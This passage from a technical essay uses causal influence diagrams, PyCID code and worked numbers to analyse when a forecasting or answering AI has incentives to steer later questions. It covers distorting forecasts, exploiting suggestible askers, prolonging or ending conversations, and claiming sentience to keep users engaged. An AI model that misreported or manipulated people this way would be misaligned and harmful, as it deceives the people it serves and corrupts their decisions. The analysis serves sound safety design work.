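**A user who chooses follow-ups freely.** The arrows A₁ → B₂ and B₂ → Q₂ are both present, as they are for the organiser. If no answer can change some of the asker's traits, a single node can represent those traits for the whole run, with arrows to every question. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) treats a user's true preferences this way, with one node that affects the user's ratings at every step. This is a strong assumption, because with no arrows into the node, recommendations can't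 change the user's preferences.

**If the list is fixed in advance**, all the questions depend on B₁ and none on B₂. The first answer may still affect how later questions resolve, if people read it and act on it before those questions settle. It can also change which event a question refers to, even though the wording is fixed. "Will it rain on 20 April?" always refers to the same event, but "Will it rain at the second concert?" refers to a different one if the organiser moves the concert because of the first forecast. The diagram then needs a path from A₁ through the schedule to Y₂.

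**Questions from another program.** The arrows into Q₂ come from whatever the program takes as input. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw a similar arrangement, in which one AI service's output is another's input. A program that writes follow-up questions about the previous answer needs a direct arrow from A₁ to Q₂. If it takes its topics from the news, the path is A₁ → W₁ → Q₂, provided the answer can affect the news. If it draws questions at random from a fixed stock, there is no path from A₁ to Q₂. If developers train the program to maximise a score, Q₂ is another agent's decision, and that agent's policy must also be held fixed.

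### Merging the asker and the world

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues allow modellers some freedom to merge nodes, since a coarser diagram is easier to read. But merging the asker and the world into one node hides the distinction this analysis depends on. In the concert example, the merged node would contain the weather, the schedule and the organiser's opinions. A control incentive on that node could mean that the forecaster gains by changing the organiser's mind, or by changing something else in the node.

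Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) give an example from social media in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They begin with a "naive" diagram that has one state node at each step, which in practice contains a record of the user's clicks. Then they imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. If the system now recommends an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to click on it, although the two records are identical. One symptom of the mistake is that cases that look the same in the diagram turn out differently for a systematic reason.

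Another symptom is that the diagram can't distinguish influence the designers want from influence they don't. They want recommendations to lead to clicks, so a path from the recommendation through the state to the reward looks harmless. When Kasirzadeh and Evans add a node for the user's interests at each step, a second path appears, from the recommendation through the user's later interests to later clicks and reward.

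They also trained a recommender on simulated users who became more partisan when they saw articles from the opposing side. The recommender learned to show left-wing users right-wing articles early on, despite the low chance of a click, because those users then clicked more reliably on left-wing ones. This shows that a standard learning algorithm can find and use a path that the naive diagram leaves out. It is not evidence about real users, because the researchers built the users' reaction to opposing articles into the simulation.

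### Leaving out unintended arrows

An arrow represents what could happen, whether or not the designers intended it. If they send the answers only to a log file, but engineers read the log before writing the next month's questions, an arrow from A₁ to B₂ still belongs in the diagram.

The diagram may be missing an arrow if later questions vary with earlier answers but it has no path between them. Correlation alone doesn't show that an arrow is missing, because an asker worried about storms may ask about them twice whatever the first answer was. A better check is to replace A₁ in some runs with an answer chosen at random from a harmless set. If the later questions then differ by more than chance would explain, an arrow is missing. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since the asker might react only to answers that weren't in the set.

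It also helps to write down every missing arrow as an assumption. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do this for their agents, assuming for example that the reward function can't directly affect the rest of the world. This could fail if other people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. They remark that such assumptions are easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

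### Unknown and changing structure

Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge in both their 2019 and 2021 papers on incentives that the modeller must know the causal structure. Everitt, Carey and colleagues add that the design of the agent and its objective often settles much of that structure. For an answerer, the design doesn't settle the arrows into Bᵢ, which depend on what people do with the answers. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures. A shortcut for the control test is to include every doubtful arrow. Deleting an arrow can't create a directed path, so if the diagram with all the doubtful arrows has no path through a variable, the diagrams with fewer of them don't either.

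The right diagram also depends on what the analyst wants to know. The arrows described here represent the world in which people use the answerer, but a training process may optimise something with a different structure. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) explicitly uses its diagrams to represent the structure that the learning algorithm optimises, which may differ from the true one.

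According to both papers on incentives, diagrams are also poor at representing a structure that changes along the way. Such changes are common in a run of questions, because one answer can determine what the next question is about. The answer to the organiser's second question can affect the resolution if the question is whether the concert will sell out, but not if it is about rain. A single diagram must include the arrows for both cases, so it may admit incentives that exist in only one of them. Drawing a separate diagram for each case avoids this, but then neither diagram shows that the first answer helped determine which case arose. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note that decision trees, which branch at every outcome, are more flexible here but less compact.

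The run may also end early, for example if a gloomy forecast makes the organiser cancel the second concert. The modeller can represent this by giving Q₂ an extra value, "no question", with a fixed score. This score is part of the scoring scheme and should be chosen as carefully as the weights. If it is 0, a cancellation leaves a season forecaster worse off, because an honest forecast for either month would have an expected score above 0.

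## Reading the diagram under per-question and summed reward

After drawing the arrows and writing down the weights, the modeller can follow paths through the diagram to check for an incentive to use an answer to influence a later question. Under a rule from Everitt, Carey and colleagues, a control incentive on a variable is possible exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through that variable to a utility node. In a series of questions, the weights determine which scores are utility nodes, and therefore which paths count.

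### The proposition

Take one answer Aᵢ as the decision, specify a policy for every other answer, and let Qₖ be a later question.

**Proposition.** The diagram admits a control incentive for Aᵢ on Qₖ if and only if it has a directed path from Aᵢ to Qₖ and a directed path from Qₖ to some score Rⱼ with *w*ᵢⱼ ≠ 0.

**Proof.** Since every other answer follows a specified policy, Aᵢ is the only decision. It maximises the expected value of Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼRⱼ. A term with a weight of zero is always zero, so we can drop it, and the terms that remain are the utility nodes. By the published criterion, the diagram admits a control incentive on Qₖ exactly when a directed path runs from Aᵢ through Qₖ to one of them. Cutting such a path at Qₖ gives the two paths in the proposition. Conversely, any two paths of that sort join into one, because in a diagram without loops the second path can't return to a node on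 the first. ∎

The proposition applies an existing theorem and adds only a translation: specified policies turn the run into a problem with a single decision, and non-zero weights pick out the utility nodes. (*MONA* has a similar theorem for its own training method.)

The condition refers to "some score" because the weight on question *k* may be zero. Suppose a developer scores only the last of three answers. The first answer may still have a control incentive on the second question, through the path A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → A₂ → B₃ → Q₃ → Y₃ → R₃. The answerer could gain from a second question whose answer leads the asker to an easy third one.

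### Later questions under summed reward

Under summed reward, half of the condition always holds. Every question has an arrow to its resolution and every resolution has an arrow to its score, so the path Qₖ → Yₖ → Rₖ always exists, and Rₖ has nonzero weight. So the modeller only has to look for a path from Aᵢ to Qₖ.

An asker who reads the first answer and then freely chooses the second question creates a path from that answer to that question, A₁ → B₂ → Q₂. This path is enough for the diagram to admit the incentive, even if the asker isn't gullible, the answer affects nothing else in the world, and the answerer doesn't remember what it said. The same is true of a program that writes follow-up questions about the previous answer.

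The path also passes through B₂, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the asker's beliefs. Carey and colleagues quote a similar worry from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said a social media algorithm trained by reinforcement learning "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". In their diagram, the user's opinions lie between the posts the algorithm selects and the clicks it is trained to increase. Similarly, an organiser's beliefs lie between the first forecast and the second score.

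The model that proves a path can produce an incentive is artificial, but the incentive also exists with the squared-error score and an honest second forecast. In the two-concert season, suppose the organiser moves the second concert to August if the first forecast reaches some threshold, and otherwise holds it in April. Take any optimal first forecast, and let *d* be a forecast on the other side of the threshold. The control test keeps the first score but gives the second concert the date it would have had under *d*. An honest second forecast has an expected score about 0.2 higher in August than in April, so the two sides of the test differ by about 0.2 times the weight *w*₁₂. The control incentive is therefore present whenever that weight is not zero, whichever first forecast is optimal.

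### Later questions under per-question reward

Under per-question reward, Rᵢ is the only score with a non-zero weight for Aᵢ. A control incentive on Qₖ would therefore need a path from Aᵢ through Qₖ to Rᵢ. If the score on question *i* is final before the asker poses question *k*, no such path exists, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. The same reasoning applies to everything else that happens after Rᵢ is final, including later answers, later resolutions and the asker's later beliefs.

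Under per-question reward, settling each question before choosing the next is sufficient to remove the incentive to steer, but it isn't always necessary. The organiser in the two-concert season chooses the second date before the first concert takes place, so the first question is still open. But moving the second concert can't change the weather at the first, so the diagram has no path from Q₂ to R₁. If a later question can affect an earlier one that is still open, per-question reward may leave an incentive to steer.

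The proposition shows why an asker needs both precautions that Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend, episodic reward and settling each question before moving on to the next. Episodic reward alone allows a path from Qₖ back to Rᵢ. Settling the questions one at a time does not remove the path from Qₖ to Rₖ, which matters if the answerer is scored on its total reward.

In reinforcement learning terms, per-question reward with questions settled in turn makes each answer a contextual bandit problem, in which a program observes a situation, acts once and receives a reward for that action. Summed reward makes the run closer to a Markov decision process, in which actions also affect later situations. In the diagram that Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw for such a process, every action has a path through the next state to later rewards. In a run of questions, the asker and the world together are the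 state.

Per-question reward removes the incentive to steer future questions, but a forecast can still influence them. If rain is very likely in April, an honest forecast may persuade the organiser to move the next concert. The forecaster gains nothing from the move, so it has no reason to adjust the forecast to bring it about.

### Later resolutions

The proof also works with a resolution Yₖ in place of the question Qₖ. A control incentive on Yₖ is possible exactly when a directed path runs from Aᵢ to Yₖ and on to a score with a non-zero weight. Under summed reward, the part of the path from Yₖ to such a score again always exists, because Yₖ has an arrow to Rₖ.

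Fixing the list of questions in advance removes every path from A₁ to the choice of Q₂. But the path A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ remains if people act on the first answer in ways that affect the second outcome. In an example of a self-fulfilling prediction from Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, a trusted system predicts that a company's stock will be worthless in a week, and the prediction drives the company into bankruptcy. Suppose the asker has written a list of 52 questions, one for each week of the year, asking whether the company will still be in business on Friday. If the first prediction bankrupts the company, the other 51 questions become very easy, even though the list was fixed in advance.

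Per-question reward removes the incentive to make those 51 questions easy, provided each is settled before the next. The first week's prediction can still raise its own score by affecting that week's outcome, since the path A₁ → W₁ → Y₁ → R₁ ends at the only score used to reward it.

A fixed list of questions is enough when no answer can change a later resolution. For example, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that a computer can check a proposed proof of a theorem, so the answer has no effect on what counts as correct. If an asker fixes a list of theorems to prove, or of questions about last year's rainfall that reliable records can settle, summed reward creates no control incentive on the questions or the resolutions.

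When the asker is free to choose, the diagram can admit a control incentive on a resolution that nobody can change. The forecaster has no power over the weather, but the path A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂ still passes through Y₂ because moving the concert changes *which* day's weather settles the second question. The modeller can check whether the answer can also affect the event itself by deleting the arrows into Q₂ and looking again for a path to Y₂. No path remains in the rain example, but the path through W₁ remains in the bankruptcy example.

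The following table gives the verdicts for A₁ in a run of two questions, assuming that nothing about the second question can affect the first score.

| Variable and situation | Path from A₁ to a score | Per-question reward | Discounted sum | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₂, chosen by an asker who has read A₁ | A₁ → B₂ → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂ | no | possible | possible |
| B₂, the beliefs of that asker | the same path | no | possible | possible |
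| Q₂, from a list fixed in advance | none through Q₂ | no | no | no |
| Y₂, fixed list, readers can affect the outcome | A₁ → W₁ → W₂ → Y₂ → R₂ | no | possible | possible |
| Y₂, fixed list, nobody can affect the outcome | none through Y₂ | no | no | no |
| Y₁, readers can affect the outcome | A₁ → W₁ → Y₁ → R₁ | possible | possible | possible |
| Y₁, nobody can affect the outcome | none through Y₁ | no | no | no |

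The columns for the discounted and plain sums are identical because any γ above 0 gives every later score a positive weight. Heavier discounting weakens the incentive and may leave it too weak to change any answer, but the diagram rules out the incentive only if the later weights are exactly zero.

### An observed trait of the asker

The weights also affect which facts about the asker an answerer has reason to use. Suppose that some organisers are more suggestible than others. A suggestible organiser moves the second concert to August if the first forecast is 0.6 or more, while a stubborn one always keeps it in April. Before making the first forecast, the forecaster sees a profile that reveals which sort of organiser this is. Suggestibility, S, affects the organiser's later beliefs but has no bearing on whether it rains at the first concert:

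```
S - - - > A₁ ------> R₁ <------ Y₁
|         |
|         v
+-------> B₂ ------> Q₂ ------> Y₂ ------> R₂
```

The drawing leaves out Q₁, A₂ and the two states of the world, but the analysis includes all of them. The first step of the response test is to check whether S is a requisite observation, treating A₁ and Q₁ as known.

Under per-question reward, R₁ is the only utility node. These are the paths to it that matter:

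- S → A₁ → R₁ is blocked at A₁, which is known.
- S → B₂ ← A₁ → R₁ is blocked at B₂, an unknown collider, and again at A₁.
- S → A₁ ← Q₁ → Y₁ → R₁ is open at A₁, a known collider, but blocked at Q₁.
- S → B₂ → Q₂ → Y₂ ← W₂ ← W₁ → Y₁ → R₁ is blocked at Y₂, another unknown collider.

The remaining paths run through A₂ and R₂, and R₂ is an unobserved collider that blocks them. S is therefore nonrequisite. The minimal reduction removes the information link from S to A₁, which was the only directed path between them, so the diagram admits no response incentive on suggestibility. The squared-error score strengthens this conclusion because it has a single best report, so a forecaster who let the organiser's suggestibility change the first forecast would lose accuracy and gain nothing.

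Under summed reward, R₂ is a utility node too. The path S → B₂ → Q₂ → Y₂ → R₂ contains no known nodes or colliders, so it is open. S is now requisite, so its information link stays in the minimal reduction and the diagram admits a response incentive.

A simple example shows that the incentive can exist. Suppose the chance of rain in April is 0.5 and both scores have the same weight. For a stubborn organiser, the best first forecast is 0.5. For a suggestible one, it is 0.6, because the exaggeration lowers the expected first score by 0.01 and raises the expected second score by about 0.2. Every optimal policy therefore gives the two organisers different forecasts, even though they asked the same question and the chance of rain is the same.

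If the forecaster can't see the profile, suggestibility can still have value of information under summed reward, because the forecaster would do better if it knew how the organiser reacts. In a longer season, the first forecast could serve as an experiment, since the organiser's response would help the forecaster choose the next one.

The test can fail to separate the schemes in two ways. One is that the trait may affect the first resolution. If the question is whether a concert will sell out, and the audience reads the forecast, an accurate forecaster needs to know how suggestible the audience is. A response incentive on that trait is then possible under per-question reward too.

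The trait may also show in the question. Suppose the organiser writes, "I worry about everything. Will it rain?" This gives a path from S through Q₁ to A₁. Any useful forecaster has to read Q₁ to learn which event it is about, so the link from Q₁ to A₁ is requisite under either scheme, and the diagram admits a response incentive on S even under per-question reward. To avoid this, the modeller can split Q₁ into one node for the event and another for the personal remarks. If the remarks contain no information about the first resolution, their link to A₁ is nonrequisite under per-question reward, and the difference between the schemes reappears.

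### Checking the paths with PyCID

A path is easy to miss in a long run of questions, but PyCID, an open-source Python library, can check for paths automatically. The user enters a diagram as a list of arrows and names the decision and utility nodes, and all other nodes become chance nodes (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, *PyCID*, 2021). The incentive checks need no probabilities.

The code below describes the two-concert season, including the organiser's suggestibility. It treats A₂ as a chance node, as the proposition does, because PyCID's incentive checks cover only diagrams with a single decision.

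```python
import pycid

arrows = [
    ("Q1", "A1"), ("Q1", "Y1"), ("W1", "Y1"),
    ("A1", "R1"), ("Y1", "R1"),
    ("A1", "B2"), ("B2", "Q2"), ("W1", "W2"),
    ("Q2", "A2"), ("Q2", "Y2"), ("W2", "Y2"),
    ("A2", "R2"), ("Y2", "R2"),
    ("S", "A1"), ("S", "B2"),
]

per_question = pycid.CID(arrows, decisions=["A1"], utilities=["R1"])
summed = pycid.CID(arrows, decisions=["A1"], utilities=["R1", "R2"])

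for cid in (per_question, summed):
    print(pycid.admits_ici(cid, "A1", "Q2"),
          pycid.admits_ri(cid, "A1", "S"))
```

The function `admits_ici` applies the control criterion, and `admits_ri` applies the response criterion. By those criteria, both functions return `False` for per-question reward and `True` for summed reward.

Changing the arrows tests other situations. Running `summed.remove_edge("A1", "B2")` represents an organiser who fixes both dates in advance, which removes the control incentive on Q₂. Adding `("A1", "W1")` to the original list represents questions whose outcomes readers can influence, such as whether a concert will sell out. With that arrow in place, fixing the dates no longer removes the incentive on Y₂.

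PyCID can also list every node that admits a given incentive, or colour those nodes in a drawing. Fox and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks. The posts, the user's influenced opinions and the clicks all meet the control criterion. The posts are included because the decision lies on its own path to the score, so users should expect PyCID to list A₁ as well. The user's opinions are the concern, because the designers never meant the system to influence them.

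Fox and colleagues' article describes version 0.2.6 of *PyCID*, the Causal Incentives project's library. In 2021 the library could calculate the value of information numerically, but Fox and colleagues left numerical versions of the control and response tests for later. According to the package page, version 0.8 removed some older methods for finding equilibria in games, so parts of the article's code no longer run. This doesn't affect the incentive checks used here. GitPedia's *Pycid* entry, updated in May 2026, lists version 0.8.2, from September 2023, as the latest release.

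### From possible incentives to actual ones

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, and Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that graphical criteria can overestimate incentives. The proposition is still useful to a designer who wants to rule out an incentive to influence later questions, because that relies on the "no" entries in the table, which don't depend on the numbers.

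For the "possible" entries, we can work out how special the numbers would have to be for the incentive to vanish. Suppose that the second concert can only be in April or August, that the first forecast affects the second score only through the date, and that the second forecast is honest. The two sides of the control test then differ by

*w*₁₂ × (change in the probability of August) × (expected score in August − expected score in April)

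where the change is the one that would result from replacing the actual forecast with *d*. The product is zero for every *d* only if the weight is zero, no forecast changes the probability of August, or the two expected scores are exactly equal. With the squared-error score, they are equal only if the two months have the same chance of rain or chances that add up to 100 per cent, such as 30 and 70. An organiser who pays any attention to forecasts will therefore almost always create a control incentive, though it may be tiny. With more than two possible dates, gains and losses could also cancel out, but again only if the numbers match exactly. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues thought that a general result of this kind could probably be adapted from the one for d-separation.

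A control incentive doesn't imply steering. Suppose the chance of rain in April is 90 per cent and the organiser moves the next concert whenever the forecast reaches 0.6. An honest forecast of 0.9 is enough to move the concert, so the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. The control test still detects an incentive on Q₂, because a forecast below 0.6 would have led to a harder second question. The diagram can't show whether the answer that maximises the total reward is less accurate than the honest one.

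Memory can also make the diagram overstate an incentive. If the forecaster keeps a record of its first answer, the diagram has a path A₁ → A₂ → R₂ even for a fixed list of rain questions, and in a longer run the path could continue to any later question whose asker reads A₂. But the forecaster doesn't need its first answer to make an honest second forecast if it also remembers the evidence behind that answer. The modeller can therefore test whether A₁ is a requisite observation for A₂ and delete the arrow between them if it isn't. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues recommend repeating such deletions until none remain, and the order doesn't affect the final diagram. However, if a decision-maker forgets earlier observations, this procedure can leave some useless links in place.

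A harder objection concerns the specified policies. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that holding all but one decision fixed is not always appropriate, because other policies may adapt to the change being tested. The policy for the second forecast in the concert season does not need to adapt, because an honest policy already specifies what to report for either month. But an organiser who notices that April forecasts are always too pessimistic may stop acting on them, and the probability of August will then no longer depend on the forecast in the way the model assumed.

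The alternative is to treat the answerer's whole policy as one decision. Everitt, Fox and colleagues note that the analysis can then no longer identify which answer an incentive belongs to. A single decision also has a single set of utility nodes, so for a run of questions the diagram can't pair each answer with only its own score. If a developer compares whole policies by adding up their scores, every score becomes a utility node, and the paths from early answers to later scores count again, even if the developer calculated each score separately.

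## Calculating how strong the incentive is

Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results can't compare the strength of different incentives. That comparison requires probabilities, and a sequence of two questions is enough to show the calculation.

### An organiser with a threshold

Suppose the chance of rain at the first concert is 0.6. After reading the forecast, the organiser decides where to hold the second concert and asks the forecaster whether it will go ahead. If the forecast was 0.8 or more, the organiser books a hall, and the second concert has a 0.99 chance of going ahead. Otherwise it stays outdoors and has a 0.5 chance of going ahead. The forecaster answers this second question honestly, because nothing comes after it.

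| First report | Expected first score | Second concert | Expected second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.76 | outdoors | 0.75 | 1.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | in the hall | 0.9901 | 1.7101 |

Exaggerating from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers the score on the first question by (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 and raises the score on the second by 0.9901 − 0.75 = 0.2401. If the two scores are simply added, the best report is 0.8, because going higher would reduce accuracy further without any additional gain.

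For the control test, let *d* be the honest report of 0.6. The forecaster keeps the first score earned by reporting 0.8, but the organiser now asks the question that would have followed a report of 0.6:

E[U_{Q₂_d}] = 0.72 + 0.75 = 1.47

The actual expected total is 1.7101, so there is a control incentive on the second question. The difference of 0.2401 is the gain from the easier question before we subtract the lost accuracy. The net gain from steering is 0.2001.

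If later scores count for less, exaggerating is worthwhile only when 0.2401γ is greater than 0.04, so the discount factor γ must be above about 0.17. Below that, the control incentive remains but is too weak to change the best report, which is 0.6.

Without discounting, the forecaster would accept a distortion of up to 0.49, the square root of 0.2401, and would therefore forecast 0.8 whenever the true chance was between 0.31 and 0.8. If the booking also covered a third and a fourth concert, the gain would be 3 × 0.2401 = 0.7203, which exceeds the penalty of 0.64 for reporting 0.8 when rain is impossible. The organiser could then conclude from a forecast of 0.8 only that the true chance was no higher than 0.8.

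### The distortion formula

Most askers don't have such a sharp threshold. Suppose instead that the chance of booking the hall is 0.2 + 0.5*r*, where *r* is the first report. Each extra 0.1 in the forecast makes the hall five percentage points more likely, and the expected total is

0.76 − (*r* − 0.6)² + γ[0.75 + 0.2401 × (0.2 + 0.5*r*)]

The cost of exaggerating grows with the square of the distortion, while the gain grows in proportion to it. A small enough exaggeration therefore always pays. A distortion of 0.01, for example, costs 0.0001 and gains 0.0012 when γ = 1. To find the best report, we set the slope of the total to zero:

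−2(*r* − 0.6) + γ × 0.5 × 0.2401 = 0

Solving for *r* − 0.6 gives the general rule:

**distortion = γ × influence × score gap ÷ 2**

The influence is how much the chance of the easier question being asked rises per unit increase in the report, here 0.5. The score gap is the difference between the expected scores for honest reports on the two possible questions. With γ = 1, the distortion is 0.06, so the forecaster reports 0.66.

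The forecaster adds 0.06 whatever the true chance of rain is, unless the result would exceed 1. If forecasting a higher chance of rain led to harder questions, the influence would be negative and the forecaster would understate the chance. At the best report, the gain from influencing later questions is always twice the loss from misreporting, in this case 0.0072 against 0.0036.

With several later questions, we add up their contributions:

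distortion = ½ × Σⱼ γʲ × influenceⱼ × score gapⱼ

where *j* counts questions after the current one. If the first forecast has the same influence on five later questions, the distortion is 0.30 without discounting and the forecaster reports 0.90. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces the distortion to 0.22. If there is no discounting but the influence halves with each question, it is 0.12. In a run of fixed length, the distortion tends to shrink towards the end because fewer questions are left to benefit.

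An organiser who works out that forecasts are 0.06 too high can subtract 0.06 and base the decision on the honest number. The incentive remains, because the chance of the hall is now 0.2 + 0.5(*r* − 0.06), which rises just as steeply with the report as before. The forecaster therefore still does best by adding 0.06. The organiser can't make this correction in the threshold example, where many different chances produce the same forecast.

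The division by 2 comes from the squared-error score. Under the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the report gave to what actually happened, the rule becomes

distortion = γ × influence × score gap × *r*(1 − *r*)

Under the logarithmic score, the gap in expected score between the two questions is 0.637, and the forecaster reports about 0.67. The two scoring rules give similar results when the probability is near 0.5, but the logarithmic score allows much less distortion near 0 or 1.

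Both rules assume that the asker responds smoothly. If the response is curved, the influence is its slope at the chosen report, and the modeller should check that no distant report does better. If the response jumps at a sharp threshold, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so the modeller has to compare totals, as in the first example.

### When the answer changes a later event

A fixed list of questions removes the choice that the forecaster was exploiting, but the first answer may still affect how a later question resolves. Suppose the second question on the list is whether the ice-cream van will pull out before the season ends. The chance is 0.5, but a first forecast of 0.8 or more would alarm the owner and raise the chance to 0.9. If the forecaster knows which chance applies when the second question arrives, its expected second score rises from 0.75 to 0.91, a gain of 0.16. Reporting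 0.8 still lowers the expected first score by 0.04, so steering raises the expected total from 1.51 to 1.63. If the second score is discounted, steering still raises the total as long as the discount factor is above 0.25.

The forecaster gains from certainty and has no stake in what happens to the van. Lowering the chance from 0.5 to 0.1 would be worth the same 0.16. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 would be worth nothing, because the outcome is equally hard to predict at either probability.

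This makes small influences behave differently than they did with the hall. Suppose the van's chance is 0.5 after an honest forecast of 0.6, and rises or falls by five percentage points for each 0.1 added to or taken off the forecast. Distorting the forecast by δ then improves the second score by 0.25δ² but worsens the first by δ², so the honest forecast is best.

Suppose the list has five later questions, about five stallholders who all react in the same way. The gain is then 1.25δ², which exceeds the loss at every distance, so the forecaster reports the probability farthest from the true one. If the true probability of rain is 0.6, it reports 0. It forecasts that the day will certainly be dry when rain is more likely than not, losing 0.36 on that question and gaining 0.09 on each of the five later ones.

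The size of the difference in the control test depends on which variable we test. In the threshold version, forcing the owner's plans back to what they would have been after an honest forecast gives 0.72 + 0.75 = 1.47, which is 0.16 below the actual total. Forcing only the resolution back gives 0.72 + 0.59 = 1.31, which is 0.32 below, because the second forecast stays at 0.9 although the event now has a chance of 0.5. The net gain of 0.12 doesn't depend on which variable we test, so it's the better guide to whether the forecaster will steer.

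### When the number of questions can vary

If an answer can affect whether the asker continues, the incentive depends on where the score's zero point is. The score used so far, 1 minus the squared error, is never negative, so an extra question can't lower the total. Subtracting the 1 leaves the score proper but makes it never positive, so an extra question can't raise the total. The table gives the expected results for an honest forecaster whose first question has a chance of 0.6.

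| Objective | Asker stops | Asks a hard question (0.5) | Asks an easy question (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 1 − squared error | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| Sum of − squared error | −0.24 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| Average of 1 − squared error | 0.76 | 0.755 | 0.875 |

When scores are positive, the forecaster benefits from being asked more questions. Even a question as unpredictable as a coin toss adds 0.75 to the total score, about three times the gap between the hard question and the easy one. If the chance of a hard follow-up rises with the report at the rate of 0.5 used above, the formula gives a distortion of 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ 2, or about 0.19. The incentive to prolong the questioning can therefore be much stronger than the incentive to make the questions easy.

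Negative scores favour shorter runs. The same influence would now make the forecaster understate the chance of rain by about 0.06 to avoid the follow-up. The logarithmic score is never positive either, so a developer who adds up logarithmic scores creates an incentive to end the conversation.

Averaging removes the effect of the zero point, because adding a constant to every score raises every average by the same amount. What remains is a preference for easy questions. Another question raises the average only if its score is above the average so far, so a forecaster with a good record would rather stop than face a hard question. Averaging also gives each score a weight of one divided by the number of questions, and that number may itself depend on the answers. When the number is fixed, all three objectives recommend the same reports. (Adjusting each score for the difficulty of its question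 is a larger change to the design.)

There is some evidence that the way a chatbot answers affects the length of the run. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed about 324,000 conversations on compar:IA, a service on which visitors compare answers from two models. Only about 23 per cent of visitors asked a second question, and slower first answers made them less likely to do so. Later in the conversation, when about half of visitors continued after each turn, answers that took 2.7 times as long reduced that share by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points, depending on the method. The smallest estimate was too imprecise to exclude zero. An answerer doesn't control speed through the content of its answer, but the result shows that the decision to continue depends on more than the asker's need for information.

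The content of messages may matter more. In the chat logs from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They lasted more than 50 per cent longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and a user already absorbed in the conversation may both prompt such messages and stay longer. But if even part of the association is causal, a positive score summed over the run would reward a chatbot for claiming to be sentient.

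### How answers change what people ask next

The influence in the distortion formula is a property of the asker, and nobody seems to have measured it directly for probability forecasts. The closest evidence is about search results and chatbot suggestions.

Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025), in *The Power of Framing*, asked 600 people in the United States to enter a news query, choose one of three headlines and then enter another query, for six rounds. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each query and headline as a list of numbers, and measured how close these lists were. They estimated that about 65 per cent of the direction of the next query came from the person's previous query and 35 per cent from the headline they had just chosen. The similarity to earlier headlines faded slightly with each round.

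The 35 per cent probably overstates the headline's effect. People chose the headlines themselves, so an existing interest could explain both the choice and the next query. Poudel and colleagues found that the real pairs were more similar than randomly shuffled ones, but shuffling also breaks the link with the person's interests. The experiment randomly varied how the headlines framed the news. When people saw headlines that emphasised conflict or strategy, their next queries were less similar to the headline they had chosen than the control group's were. So presentation changes what people ask, but it doesn't always make their queries more similar to what they have just read.

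Chatbots can influence the next question more openly, by suggesting it. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes suggestions designed to lead a conversation in a more useful or engaging direction, and says they are increasingly central to large systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Doubao. In these products, the arrow from one answer to the next question is deliberate.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people follow such leads, using the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who requested and donated their data. In 18.3 per cent of turns, the user followed a direction the chatbot had proposed. In 24.6 per cent, the user ignored one, and in the rest the chatbot proposed nothing. People therefore followed about 43 per cent of the proposals. After OpenAI released GPT-4o, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one proposal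 rose from about 11 per cent to almost 50 per cent.

An influence of 0.43 would be close to the 0.5 in the worked example, but it is better treated as a rough upper limit, because some users would have gone in that direction anyway. A proposal could also be a simple request for missing details, which most people would supply. The analysis left out single-turn conversations, so it missed anyone who ignored a first suggestion and left. GPT-4o did the labelling, and it agreed with human judges on 75 per cent of the turns they checked.

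Unlike exaggerating a forecast, adding a suggestion such as "Would you like to know about the hall?" to an honest one does not reduce its accuracy. The squared penalty that limits distortion doesn't apply to the suggestion, so an answerer under summed reward does best to suggest whichever question it expects to score highest on. If the suggestion is certain to work, the answerer has no reason to distort the forecast as well. If it only raises the chance of the easy question by a fixed amount, the forecast's influence is unchanged and the formula gives the same distortion as before. An accurate first answer is therefore weak evidence that an answerer isn't influencing the questions.

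### How answers change what people believe and do

An answer can also affect later questions and events by changing the asker's mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

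The two results give a sense of scale, although they concern opinions about a policy rather than decisions about what to ask. With the score gap of 0.2401, an influence of 0.01 produces a distortion of 0.0012 for one later question. Reaching the 0.30 of the earlier example would take 250 later questions, all influenced equally, or about 12 if the influence were 0.21. Covert influence of this size hardly matters over a short run of questions, but it could matter for a system that optimises its total score over hundreds of questions from the same person, provided the effect lasts.

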